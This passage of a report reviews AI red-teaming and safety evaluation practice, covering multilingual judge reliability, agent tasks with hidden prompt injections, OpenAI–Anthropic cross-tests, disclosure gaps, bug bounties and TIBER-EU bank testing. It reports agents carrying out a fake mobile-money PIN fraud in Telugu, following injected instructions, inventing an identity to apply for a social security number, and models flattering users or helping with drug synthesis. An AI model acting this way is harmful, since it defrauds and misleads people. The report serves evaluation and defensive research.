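| Failure rate, according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Refusals, according to annotators | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals that the judge missed | 85 (56%) | 74 (33%) |

The judge missed at least half of the failures, but because most responses were harmless, it still agreed with the annotators about acceptability on 90% of Model 1's responses and 95% of Model 2's. Relying on it would have halved Model 1's measured failure rate and cut Model 2's by almost two thirds. MLCommons' own judge for AILuminate errs towards false alarms, so it could give the same model a much higher failure rate on the same prompts.

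The absence of false alarms is suspicious. Annotators could see which model produced each response and what the judge had decided, and people who have just read that a response is unacceptable may be reluctant to overrule the judge. The Japanese institute recommended hiding this information in future, and in the agent exercise the organisers kept the judges' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet.

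Prompt injections against Model 1 succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For Model 2, the rates were 33% and 23%. The testers put the system's instructions and the attack into a single message, whereas a finished product would normally keep them apart, so these rates may be a poor guide to how often the attacks would work on a bank's chatbot. On the Japanese safety dataset, Model 1 did slightly better in Japanese, with 91.7% of responses acceptable against 89.6% in English, a difference of one response out of 48.

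It is also unclear how well these results describe Japanese, because the institute found that 62% of the outputs on the AILuminate prompts were in English. The experiment mostly tested English answers to Japanese prompts, which is a realistic situation but differs from what the experiment's label implies.

### Agents and a fake payment link

The next exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. An agent received a task and a choice of simulated tools, planned its steps, and either used the tools or replied to the user. Two AI judges and human annotators then examined the whole record of its reasoning and actions.

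In some tasks the user was openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as sending money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but ambiguous, such as emailing a document when two contacts had the same name. The agent passed these if it asked for clarification or finished the job without doing harm, and failed if it refused or could not operate its tools.

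One of ten tasks written by Kenya's institute shows how much the language could matter. The agent's instructions were to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and ask a customer to change the PIN of their M-Pesa mobile-money account through a fake link. When Singapore's institute ran the task, both agents refused in English but carried out the fraud in Telugu. For the Telugu version, one person corrected a machine translation and another reviewed it. The team left the names of software tools in English because programmers rarely write them in Telugu.

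The judges could be just as inconsistent. In another Kenyan task, the agent was asked to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a payment code to dial. Both agents did so in both languages, and annotators marked every response as a failure. The smaller judge, whose developer claims support only for English, correctly recorded a failure in English but wrongly recorded a pass in Telugu.

These tasks were not the same in every language. For Hindi, Singapore's translators replaced Safaricom and M-Pesa with the Indian company Airtel and its payment service. Indian users would find the Hindi version more realistic, but the change makes a difference between Hindi and Telugu results harder to attribute to language alone.

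Pass rates across the nine languages ranged from about 33% to 57% for the larger agent and from 14% to 35% for the smaller one. These were well below the rates in the multilingual exercise, though the models and tasks had also changed. A single pass rate also obscures large differences between types of task. In English, one agent passed 49% of the malicious tasks, 66% of those with hidden instructions and 68% of the ambiguous ones, while the other passed 33%, 8% and 28% respectively. France's institute concluded that an overall pass rate is extremely difficult to interpret, and Korea's recommended a separate refusal rate.

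The pass rate depended on agents' competence as well as their safety. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed for technical reasons, which lowered the pass rate even though these failures did no harm. Agents also sometimes failed to recognise a hidden instruction and copied it as plain text, which raised the pass rate because it counted as resisting the attack. On tasks with innocent users, the smaller agent was safer in Farsi than in English. The Farsi team suspected that it was worse at following injected instructions in Farsi, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

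The larger judge disagreed with annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Both were generally too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. If an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, annotators counted partial compliance as a failure, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

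Even these disagreement rates are not fully comparable. The exercise's formula leaves out tasks that annotators marked "not applicable". But in the Mandarin section, the smaller judge disagrees on 45% of fraud tasks and 65% of leaks, which cannot average below 41%, and the section lists "not applicable" verdicts as one cause. Three sections also give different English pass rates for the larger agent (57.1%, 59.5% and 60%). Singapore had distributed an automated calculator to prevent such differences, but the institutes still seem to have counted differently.

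Readers can learn little from the tests about agents in ordinary use. The institutes chose a simple set-up with few safeguards to expose the models' basic behaviour, and all the tools were simulated. In at least seven English responses, the agent seemed to recognise that the tools were simulated. One agent created a false identity, applied for a US social security number with it, and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is unclear whether the agent would have refused if it had taken the application to be real.

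### Which settings have to match

Cybersecurity tasks avoid much of the argument over judges because success means finding a hidden piece of text, as in Singapore's 2026 public challenge. The UK institute led this part of the agent exercise. It, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran two open models on two sets of such tasks. All started with the same tools, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). They then changed one setting at a time.

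Most changes made little difference. Agents that lost one programming tool used another instead, and extra instructions to reason step by step had no significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting.

Temperature was the exception. On the easier benchmark, one model's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other model's hardly changed. (The report's closing summary appears to swap the two models.) This is probably because only the stable model had additional limits on which words it could choose. Using the same temperature therefore didn't make the two models equally random, and a standard that fixed only the temperature wouldn't either.

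The limit on tokens also affected the models differently. One model reached the limit on 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, and the other on only 19%, because it stopped sooner. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, so the limit does not seem to explain the first model's poor score. Seah and colleagues advise testers to find the point at which more tokens stop helping before they set a limit. More capable models may need far more tokens, and a low limit would make them look safer than they are.

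Testers needed to repeat each task because results varied between attempts. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 49% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 57%. Uncertainty about the average stopped shrinking after about five attempts. By contrast, the institutes ran each fraud and leakage task only once per model and language. With 156 tasks, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks, so a second run could easily reverse it.

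Faults in the test environment can also distort scores. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Capable agents could have worked around most of the faults, but anyone who compared the two models' scores without reading the records of the attempts would have mistaken some broken tests for lack of skill.

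For the fraud and leakage tasks, the institutes had to agree on less technical questions, including which parts of the software to translate and whether sending medical data to a doctor without removing the patient's name counts as a leak. They also had to rewrite the judges' instructions, which at first described only ways to fail. In its summary of the lessons, the UK AI Security Institute stresses the importance of recording how an agent reached its result, because the agent's reasoning can be unsafe even when the outcome is harmless.

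### Who designed the tests

An institute can take part in a joint test without having a say in it. Adan and colleagues coded each institute's role in each exercise, producing 29 records. They separated the power to design a test from control over the computers and models needed to run it. The table covers the two exercises of 2025. "Led" means an institute led an exercise or one of its parts, and "designed" means it contributed something new, such as tasks, metrics or variations on a test, without leading.

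| Institute | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Led and ran models | Translated and annotated |
| Australia | Designed and ran models | Designed and ran models |
| France | Designed | Designed and ran models |
| South Korea | Translated and annotated | Designed and ran models |
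| EU AI Office | Advised on the analysis | Ran models |
| Kenya | Annotated | Designed |
| Canada | Translated and annotated | Translated and annotated |
| United States | Advised on the analysis | Did not take part |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating Kiswahili responses to writing new tasks, which added mobile-money fraud to the series for the first time. But others ran those tasks and scored them under rules set by the leaders. Four institutes without a leading role contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise, and Kenya was the only one of them with no record of running a model. Canada's position was similar, so national wealth cannot fully explain which institutes ran models.

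Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap". They point out that the AI judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring, so the people best placed to notice the judges' errors had the least influence over the judges. The researchers don't claim that this division of work caused the errors, but they recommend that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models.

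The evidence comes only from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' work. For the pilot, the records name only the three leaders, so seven of the 29 entries are "undocumented". The documents also can't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models. Public accounts disagree on who led the agent exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan among the leaders, while Adan and colleagues record it as a contributor.

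Letting one institute run everything also has the practical advantage of keeping the software and settings the same. But in the cybersecurity tests, three institutes ran models from a written baseline, so dividing the work more widely seems feasible if the participants specify the settings closely enough. This would require more computing and staff.

The exercises are fairly convincing evidence that governments can cooperate on testing. Institutes with different languages and laws agreed on tasks, shared the annotation work and published their disagreements. Australia also brought in researchers from universities, a national science agency and private firms. The Australian department says that the main aim was to improve methods, not to rank models, and the published results could not support a ranking because they do not identify the models. The network issued guidance on evaluation in July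 2026, but its institutes have not yet shown that following such guidance makes the results of a later exercise more consistent.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

The government exercises used models that were already public. AI companies can grant deeper access. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that each company applied its own internal tests. The two companies had no agreed method, so the exchange was not strictly a joint test.

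OpenAI tested whether the models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or deceived users. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, the companies between them also looked for flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and abilities that could undermine safety testing. Both temporarily relaxed some external safeguards for the tests.

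Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model, but both found problems. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions on making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious but regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

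VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* concludes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary chat models. It includes o4-mini among the resistant models, while Techzine lists it among those more willing to help with misuse. Both can be right, because a model may resist tricks and still comply with a harmful request that a user makes openly. But a buyer who read only one of the articles would get a very different impression of o4-mini depending on which one it was.

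The companies limited what they claimed. OpenAI was "primarily interested in understanding model propensities for harmful action", according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025). Such a test shows what a model tends to do in a staged situation, not how often users will encounter that situation. Anthropic presented the exercise as a way to help the field mature and to "establish production-ready best practices", which is a claim about methods more than about the safety of particular products. Because safeguards were relaxed for the tests, the results also reflect weaker protection than customers would have had.

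Rival companies have the skill to test each other's models and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But they also have a commercial reason to choose tests on which their own models do well, and each knows its own systems far better than the other's. An agreed set of tasks, with an outside body judging the responses, would reduce both problems.

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use, Techzine reports. The two companies do not seem to have published a second round, and both have since released much stronger models. A standard that relied on such exchanges would have to guarantee access for long enough to repeat the tests on each new model.

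## Reviews of company reports and surveys of trust

Rival companies seldom test each other's models, so outsiders usually rely on what a developer publishes about its own tests. In 2024, Feffer and Sinha examined how much outsiders could learn from such reports. They gathered six red-team exercises from public documents and news stories: Anthropic's tests of Claude 1 and Claude 2, OpenAI's of GPT-4, Microsoft's of Bing Chat, DeepMind's of an early language model called Gopher, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON.

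### Six early exercises

The scope of the exercises was often vague. One looked specifically for risks to national security, but most looked for "harmful" behaviour in general, in the hope that testers would try many kinds of attack. However, testers with little time sometimes kept returning to whichever risk produced harmful output most easily. The time spent also varied widely. Two of the reports mention red teaming that went on for six or seven months before release, while recruited crowds spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

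Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks. No report gave the full cost of the exercise, though some gave the hourly pay of crowdworkers. Keeping national security flaws secret is understandable, but there is less reason to withhold costs, which Feffer and Sinha consider fairly safe to publish. Outsiders need them to judge whether anyone except the developer could afford to repeat the work.

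All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Reports on publicly available models often left out details of the fixes, and developers had no common way to report whether a fix had worked. A reader in the railway's position would learn that testers had tricked the model, but not whether the same trick still worked.

Six exercises found by searching cannot represent the whole industry, and the companies may have done more than they disclosed. Still, the review suggests that the missing details mattered, because in every case the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

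Feffer and Sinha also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk each studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data. So most of this research concerns the failures where the choice of judge matters most. As a remedy, the review lists questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, starting with which version of the model the team will test and which safeguards are already in place.

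### What developers disclose now

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a "model card" or "system card", a document that also describes the model's training and limitations. Several reviews have checked whether these documents contain enough information for an outsider to judge the tests.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) wrote the most detailed review, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most thorough available, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each test of chemical or biological knowledge, they checked up to 23 reporting criteria, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the scores of human experts. At least one report met 16 of the criteria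 fully or in part, but no report met nearly that many on a single test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another, and the Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19.

OpenAI's o3 report obscured the model's improvement over its predecessor, o1, on a test of virology skills. It gave both models a score of 59%, using an easier format with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers later required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The report named the format but did not explain that it could hide the difference between the models.

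None of the three reports included a sample question, fully described elicitation (the techniques testers use to bring out everything a model can do), or specified what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. These gaps are relevant to red teaming because its results depend largely on the attacker's methods and number of tries. But the evidence is indirect, because the criteria cover fixed question sets and exclude red-team exercises.

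Broader reviews find similar gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, from training data to effects on society. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had made the indicators harder and added companies, which explains part of the fall. But some developers did disclose less than before. One, for example, published its training compute in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. Companies tended to publish the results of risk tests, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

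Tests in more recent reports can still be difficult to repeat. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's 2026 system card. Some depend on internal software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers cannot use. Simula considers such practices common across the industry, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about possible overlap between benchmarks and training data.

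Companies also choose which harms to report on. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rated the detail of reporting on bias, privacy, environmental impact and four other subjects, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a full account. Developers' own release reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The gap is partly due to the method, since the team found the outside studies by searching for these subjects, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out. The trend within companies is better evidence. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest release in the dataset. One of the ten people interviewed at developers said that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces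 us".

The reviews so far concern models, but the railway needs information about a finished product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that 25 of the 30 agents came with no internal safety results and 23 with no data from third-party tests. The index counts only tests of the agent itself. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose makers publish reports, but those reports don't cover the tools and permissions that a product adds.

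Promises to governments have not closed the gaps. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, the first of which was to red-team their models internally and externally. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The companies averaged 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Missing evidence counted as a "no", so a low score may mean that a company did not disclose work it had done, and the White House had not set up any way to distinguish undisclosed work from work that was never done.

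### Outside testers and the final say

The clearest improvement since 2024 is that leading developers disclose more about the versions tested and the outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each released the same version that went through the final safety tests, and Google DeepMind described the changes it made afterwards. Meta also published risk ratings for its Muse Spark model with and without safeguards. The model reached the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological misuse without them and was rated "moderate or lower" with them. Readers rarely got such specific information from the six early exercises.

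Four of the nine companies described tests by named outsiders before release.

| Company and model | Outside testers named | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK and US government institutes | Findings from before release need approval; OpenAI has the final say on its system card |
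| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | The company summarises the findings and has the final say |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Apollo Research, Irregular and others | Not specified |

Z.ai told the institute it had commissioned no such tests, and the institute found no description of any at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access an outside tester had was between two and three weeks. Both companies pay some testers and say payment never depends on the findings.

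The index has a separate entry for independent review because an outsider who runs a new test does not check the developer's own tests. In an independent review, outside experts verify the company's results and check whether its conclusions follow from them. The entry for all nine companies is "not mentioned". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information and company answers, and cannot verify them. A company could have had a private review, but the public would gain little from it. From 2028, an Illinois law will require annual outside audits of whether large developers have met the law's requirements for their own safety frameworks.

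METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a more promising precedent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a report on risks and let it publish without their approval. The paper recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It also warns about exit clauses, which let a developer stop publication and disclose only that a review took place. Such clauses may persuade more companies to take part, but they bias what the public reads. If ten companies agreed to a review and the four with the worst results stopped publication, the six published reports would make the industry look much safer than it is.

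### Why more failures can mean better testing

Even if a company published everything, readers would tend to take a large number of failures as a sign of a dangerous product. Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which would be half of 1,000 attempts but only 0.005% of 10 million. A team may also report more failures because it has learned new attacks, covered more languages or improved its detection of harmful output.

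Dividing by the number of attempts helps only if the attempts stay equally difficult. Suppose the railway's testers make 1,000 attempts each year. In the second year, the chatbot is half as likely as before to fail against both simple and expert attacks, but the testers have shifted most of their effort to expert ones.

| | Year 1: failures / attempts | Year 2: failures / attempts |
|---|---|---|
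| Simple attacks | 18 / 900 (2%) | 2 / 200 (1%) |
| Expert attacks | 20 / 100 (20%) | 80 / 800 (10%) |
| All attacks | 38 / 1,000 (3.8%) | 82 / 1,000 (8.2%) |

The overall failure rate more than doubles even though the chatbot has become safer against each kind of attack. A manager who rewarded a low overall rate would encourage testers to return to simple attacks. The railway could avoid this by repeating a fixed set of attacks every year and reporting new ones separately.

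In child safety tests, testers may not deliberately produce illegal images, so they often have to use lawful stand-ins. A low count may therefore partly reflect legal limits on testing. If a test produces illegal material by accident, the company must report it to the authorities, so more thorough testing can increase the number of official reports. The coalition has written a template that marks such reports as the product of a test, so that investigators don't search for a nonexistent suspect or victim.

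The coalition represents technology companies, which would naturally prefer the public to worry less about failure counts, but its argument also applies to reassuring figures. The coalition tells readers to treat missing information about a test as a limit on what the results can support, so a developer that reports only five failures without describing its method has given them almost no reason for confidence.

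### Researchers without an invitation

Companies would have less control over the evidence if independent researchers could test public systems freely. Anyone with an account can try to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, but the terms of service may prohibit it, and the company can close the account. Researchers may also fear legal action under US laws on computer misuse and copyright. Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and in the public interest, and who follow established rules for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension.

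The proposal depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves, and according to the paper, ending this "sole discretion" is the most important condition of the legal protection. A company embarrassed by research has an interest in judging that it was done in bad faith. But companies also need a way to tell researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers, and an independent body could make that decision using agreed criteria.

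What companies have mostly adopted are bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Future of Life Institute's review describes five programmes.

| Company | What it pays for | Highest reward | Rules on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks on harmful biological questions, and security flaws | $35,000 | Participants sign a confidentiality agreement but may say that they took part |
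| OpenAI, April to June 2026 | Jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 on biological risks | $25,000 | All prompts, responses and findings are confidential |
| Google | AI vulnerabilities and abuse, including harmful actions by an AI | $20,000 | Researchers choose when to publish but should give notice |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | $30,000 | Researchers must first give Meta reasonable time to investigate |
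| xAI | Conventional security flaws, excluding model behaviour | $20,000 | Findings are confidential until xAI closes the report |

These programmes help to find flaws, and a reward of $35,000 can attract skilled people, but they protect researchers much less than the proposed safe harbours would. Meta offers legal protection only to researchers who act in good faith and comply fully with its terms. Most of the programmes would not cover someone who wanted to measure how often a model gives false refund advice, or how it treats speakers of a dialect. The confidentiality rules at Anthropic and OpenAI also prevent participants from publishing the comparisons between companies that buyers would find most useful.

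A related proposal is coordinated flaw disclosure, in which a researcher tells everyone who can fix a flaw, gives them time to do so and then publishes it. Reuel and colleagues suggest that this and safe harbours could reduce developers' fear of legal or reputational harm. Coordination matters particularly in AI because many products share a model. If someone breaks the railway's chatbot through a weakness in the underlying model, the model's developer and every other business that uses the model need to know, but a bounty that binds the finder to secrecy informs only one of them.

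Anthropic took a first step in this direction during the early exercises, with a pilot for sharing the national security flaws found in Claude 2 with those affected. The pilot was still under development when Feffer and Sinha wrote about it. A common format for flaw reports would make such sharing easier without requiring companies to agree on a single attack success rate.

### Do people trust a tested product more?

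Better reports might give people good reason to trust a system, but people won't necessarily respond to them. Specialists clearly approve of independent testing. Feffer and Sinha cite a survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models". ("AGI labs" are companies trying to build AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) The survey asked people close to the field about good practice, so it doesn't show whether members of the public would trust a chatbot more after such a test.

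Consumers also say that certificates matter. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites Todd and Seay's (2020) analysis of two large US investor surveys. Around 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers (automated investment services) rated professional designations or certification as very important when looking for a financial adviser. People may overstate how much they care about a certificate when asked directly in a survey. Experiments avoid this by showing a label to only some participants and comparing how the two groups respond.

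Studies of trust labels have produced conflicting results. The robo-adviser paper reviews earlier studies and reports that seals on shopping websites increased trust and eased customers' worries, while a 2008 study of labels and a 2024 study of AI certification labels found no effect. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one experiment in which AI trust labels increased trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase. One explanation for the null results is that participants did not know what the labels meant. A seal on a shopping site may work because customers have seen it many times, which would not be true of a new AI label.

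In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested whether the choice of label changes how people see the technology. In an online study, 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then judged three scenarios and answered questions about the technology. The word "trustworthy" had no significant effect on how people judged the scenarios. It did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, although participants had learned nothing about any safety test that could justify the difference.

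The largest of these experiments used warnings instead of certificates. In the preregistered study *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people encountered a sycophantic AI system, which tends to tell users what they want to hear. One group saw no label, and the others saw a notice that the system was an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning about its possible impact. The AI notice made no detectable difference.

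The two stronger warnings lowered trust slightly. The study measures effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. For trust in the system's morals, *d* was −0.18 with the sycophancy warning and −0.16 with the impact warning. For trust in its performance, *d* was −0.11 with both, an effect smaller than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest of interest. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.18 means a random person from the unlabelled group would report more trust than a random person from the warned group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

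The warnings had even less effect on what people did. Participants rated the system as less objective and said they were less likely to return to it, but its advice influenced them nearly as much as before. Researchers testing whether a safety label protects people therefore need to measure decisions as well as opinions. The experiment also can't show how much trust a successful red-team test would add, because a warning about one defect is very different from a certificate.

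### Trust that the tests justify

An increase in trust supports the case for common standards only if that trust is justified. Suppose one chatbot fails on 1% of realistic requests and another on 20%, and both carry an "independently red-teamed" seal. If the seal increases people's trust in both equally, it misleads users of the second. A good label would make people rely more on the first chatbot and less on the second.

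The robo-adviser paper describes a 2020 study that proposed a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness below which labels can raise trust in a system and above which they add nothing. If that holds for AI safety, a seal would raise trust most in the least trustworthy products. The issuer would then need to set a demanding threshold and withdraw the seal when a product changed.

Whether a label deserves trust depends on the test behind it. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that even a rigorous evaluation can offer little insight if evaluators report the results selectively. It asks them to disclose who they are, what they covered, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed their work. A buyer could use this information to tell whether evaluators spent three weeks testing a model without its safeguards or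 an afternoon testing the public version.

Full disclosure doesn't make a test good. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which sets out the criteria that Reed and colleagues applied, states that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed". A developer could fully describe a test that uses ten harmless prompts and a judge that misses half the failures. Experts could see from the report that the test was worthless, but a member of the public who saw only "meets the reporting standard" might trust the product more. Reporting rules therefore help most when somebody competent reads the reports and can publish an unfavourable opinion.

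None of the label experiments described here tested a red-teaming standard, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that one would produce justified trust. A direct experiment would need products whose failure rates the researchers already knew. Some participants would see each company's own red-team report, and these reports would differ in their methods and numbers of tries. Others would see results from a common test. The researchers would check which group more often chose the safer product, and whether people relied less on products that had done badly. The public and professional buyers would be worth testing separately, since a buyer at the railway has more time to read the report and can refuse to sign the contract.

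## The record of standard security testing in banking and software

Banks and software makers adopted common security tests and scores long before AI chatbots were red-teamed, so their experience gives some idea of what a standard for AI could achieve. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for red teaming financial institutions, sets a procedure for the tests but doesn't score the results. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, regardless of how they were found.

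### How a TIBER-EU test works

TIBER stands for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming". In a TIBER test, a bank hires people to break into its live systems as a criminal gang or a hostile state might, and the staff who defend those systems do not know it is a test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) divides the work among five groups.

| Group | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few senior people at the bank | Run the test in secret and manage its risks |
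| Threat intelligence provider | An outside company | Work out who might attack the bank, and how |
| Red team | Usually an outside company | Carry out the attacks |
| Blue team | The bank's other staff and its suppliers | Defend the bank, unaware of the test |
| Test manager | An official at the responsible authority | Check that the test follows the rules |

Preparation takes up to six months. The bank chooses which critical functions to include, and the control team sets the attackers at least one goal, or "flag", for each system, such as altering data or shutting down a service. The intelligence provider then spends about four weeks looking for leaked passwords, revealing posts by employees and signs of likely attackers. The provider proposes scenarios, and the bank picks at least three. One may be a "scenario X", based on a kind of attack that nobody has seen yet.

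The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks. If the bank's outer defences hold, the control team can give the red team a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, so that there is time to test the inner defences too. The red team records each leg-up in its report.

Afterwards the control team tells the blue team what happened. Attackers and defenders write separate reports, replay the attack step by step and discuss what the attackers could have done with more time. The bank is not graded pass or fail, but it then draws up a remediation plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed fix, the people responsible and an expected completion date.

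### Secrecy, compulsion and mutual recognition

Secrecy during the test keeps it realistic, because staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. Details stay secret afterwards because a full report would show criminals how to attack the bank. Everyone involved refers to the bank by a code name, and even the summary for officials must be "highly sanitised", according to the *TIBER-NL Test Summary*, a template from the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB).

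These tests were voluntary until the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) took effect in January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out who must take them, including systemically important banks, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment firms that handled over €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm if its risks do not justify a test. The regulation follows the TIBER-EU method, including the 12-week minimum. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. According to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a seminar on financial regulation, about 80 banking groups had received notice by March 2026 that they must test. Firms must normally test every three years.

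A bank that operates in several countries could face a separate test in each. DORA, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), therefore requires authorities to issue an attestation after a properly conducted test, so that other authorities can recognise the test. The attestation gives the dates, the functions covered, the length of the attack phase and whether the testers met the required standards. If the bank or its testers compromise the secrecy or quality of the test, the test manager can refuse to recognise it. The attestation covers only how the test was done, so an authority has to read the summary and the remediation plan to learn how well the bank defended itself.

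### Lessons from the Netherlands

The Dutch programme began in 2016 and became the model for TIBER-EU two years later. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019), written by two DNB employees, describes how DNB won the banks' cooperation. The main worry was that supervisors might act immediately on what a test uncovered, which would lead banks to avoid daring tests. DNB therefore kept its testing team apart from its supervisors. The supervisors received a summary and looked at the remediation plan, but could read the details only on the bank's premises.

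DNB also made participation voluntary, tested itself in the first round and started testing before the rules were finished. The pilot showed that having each bank commission its own study of general threats was wasteful, so the organisers decided to provide a shared one. Banks were willing to share lessons in small confidential meetings, where experts decided on the spot what to reveal and put nothing in writing.

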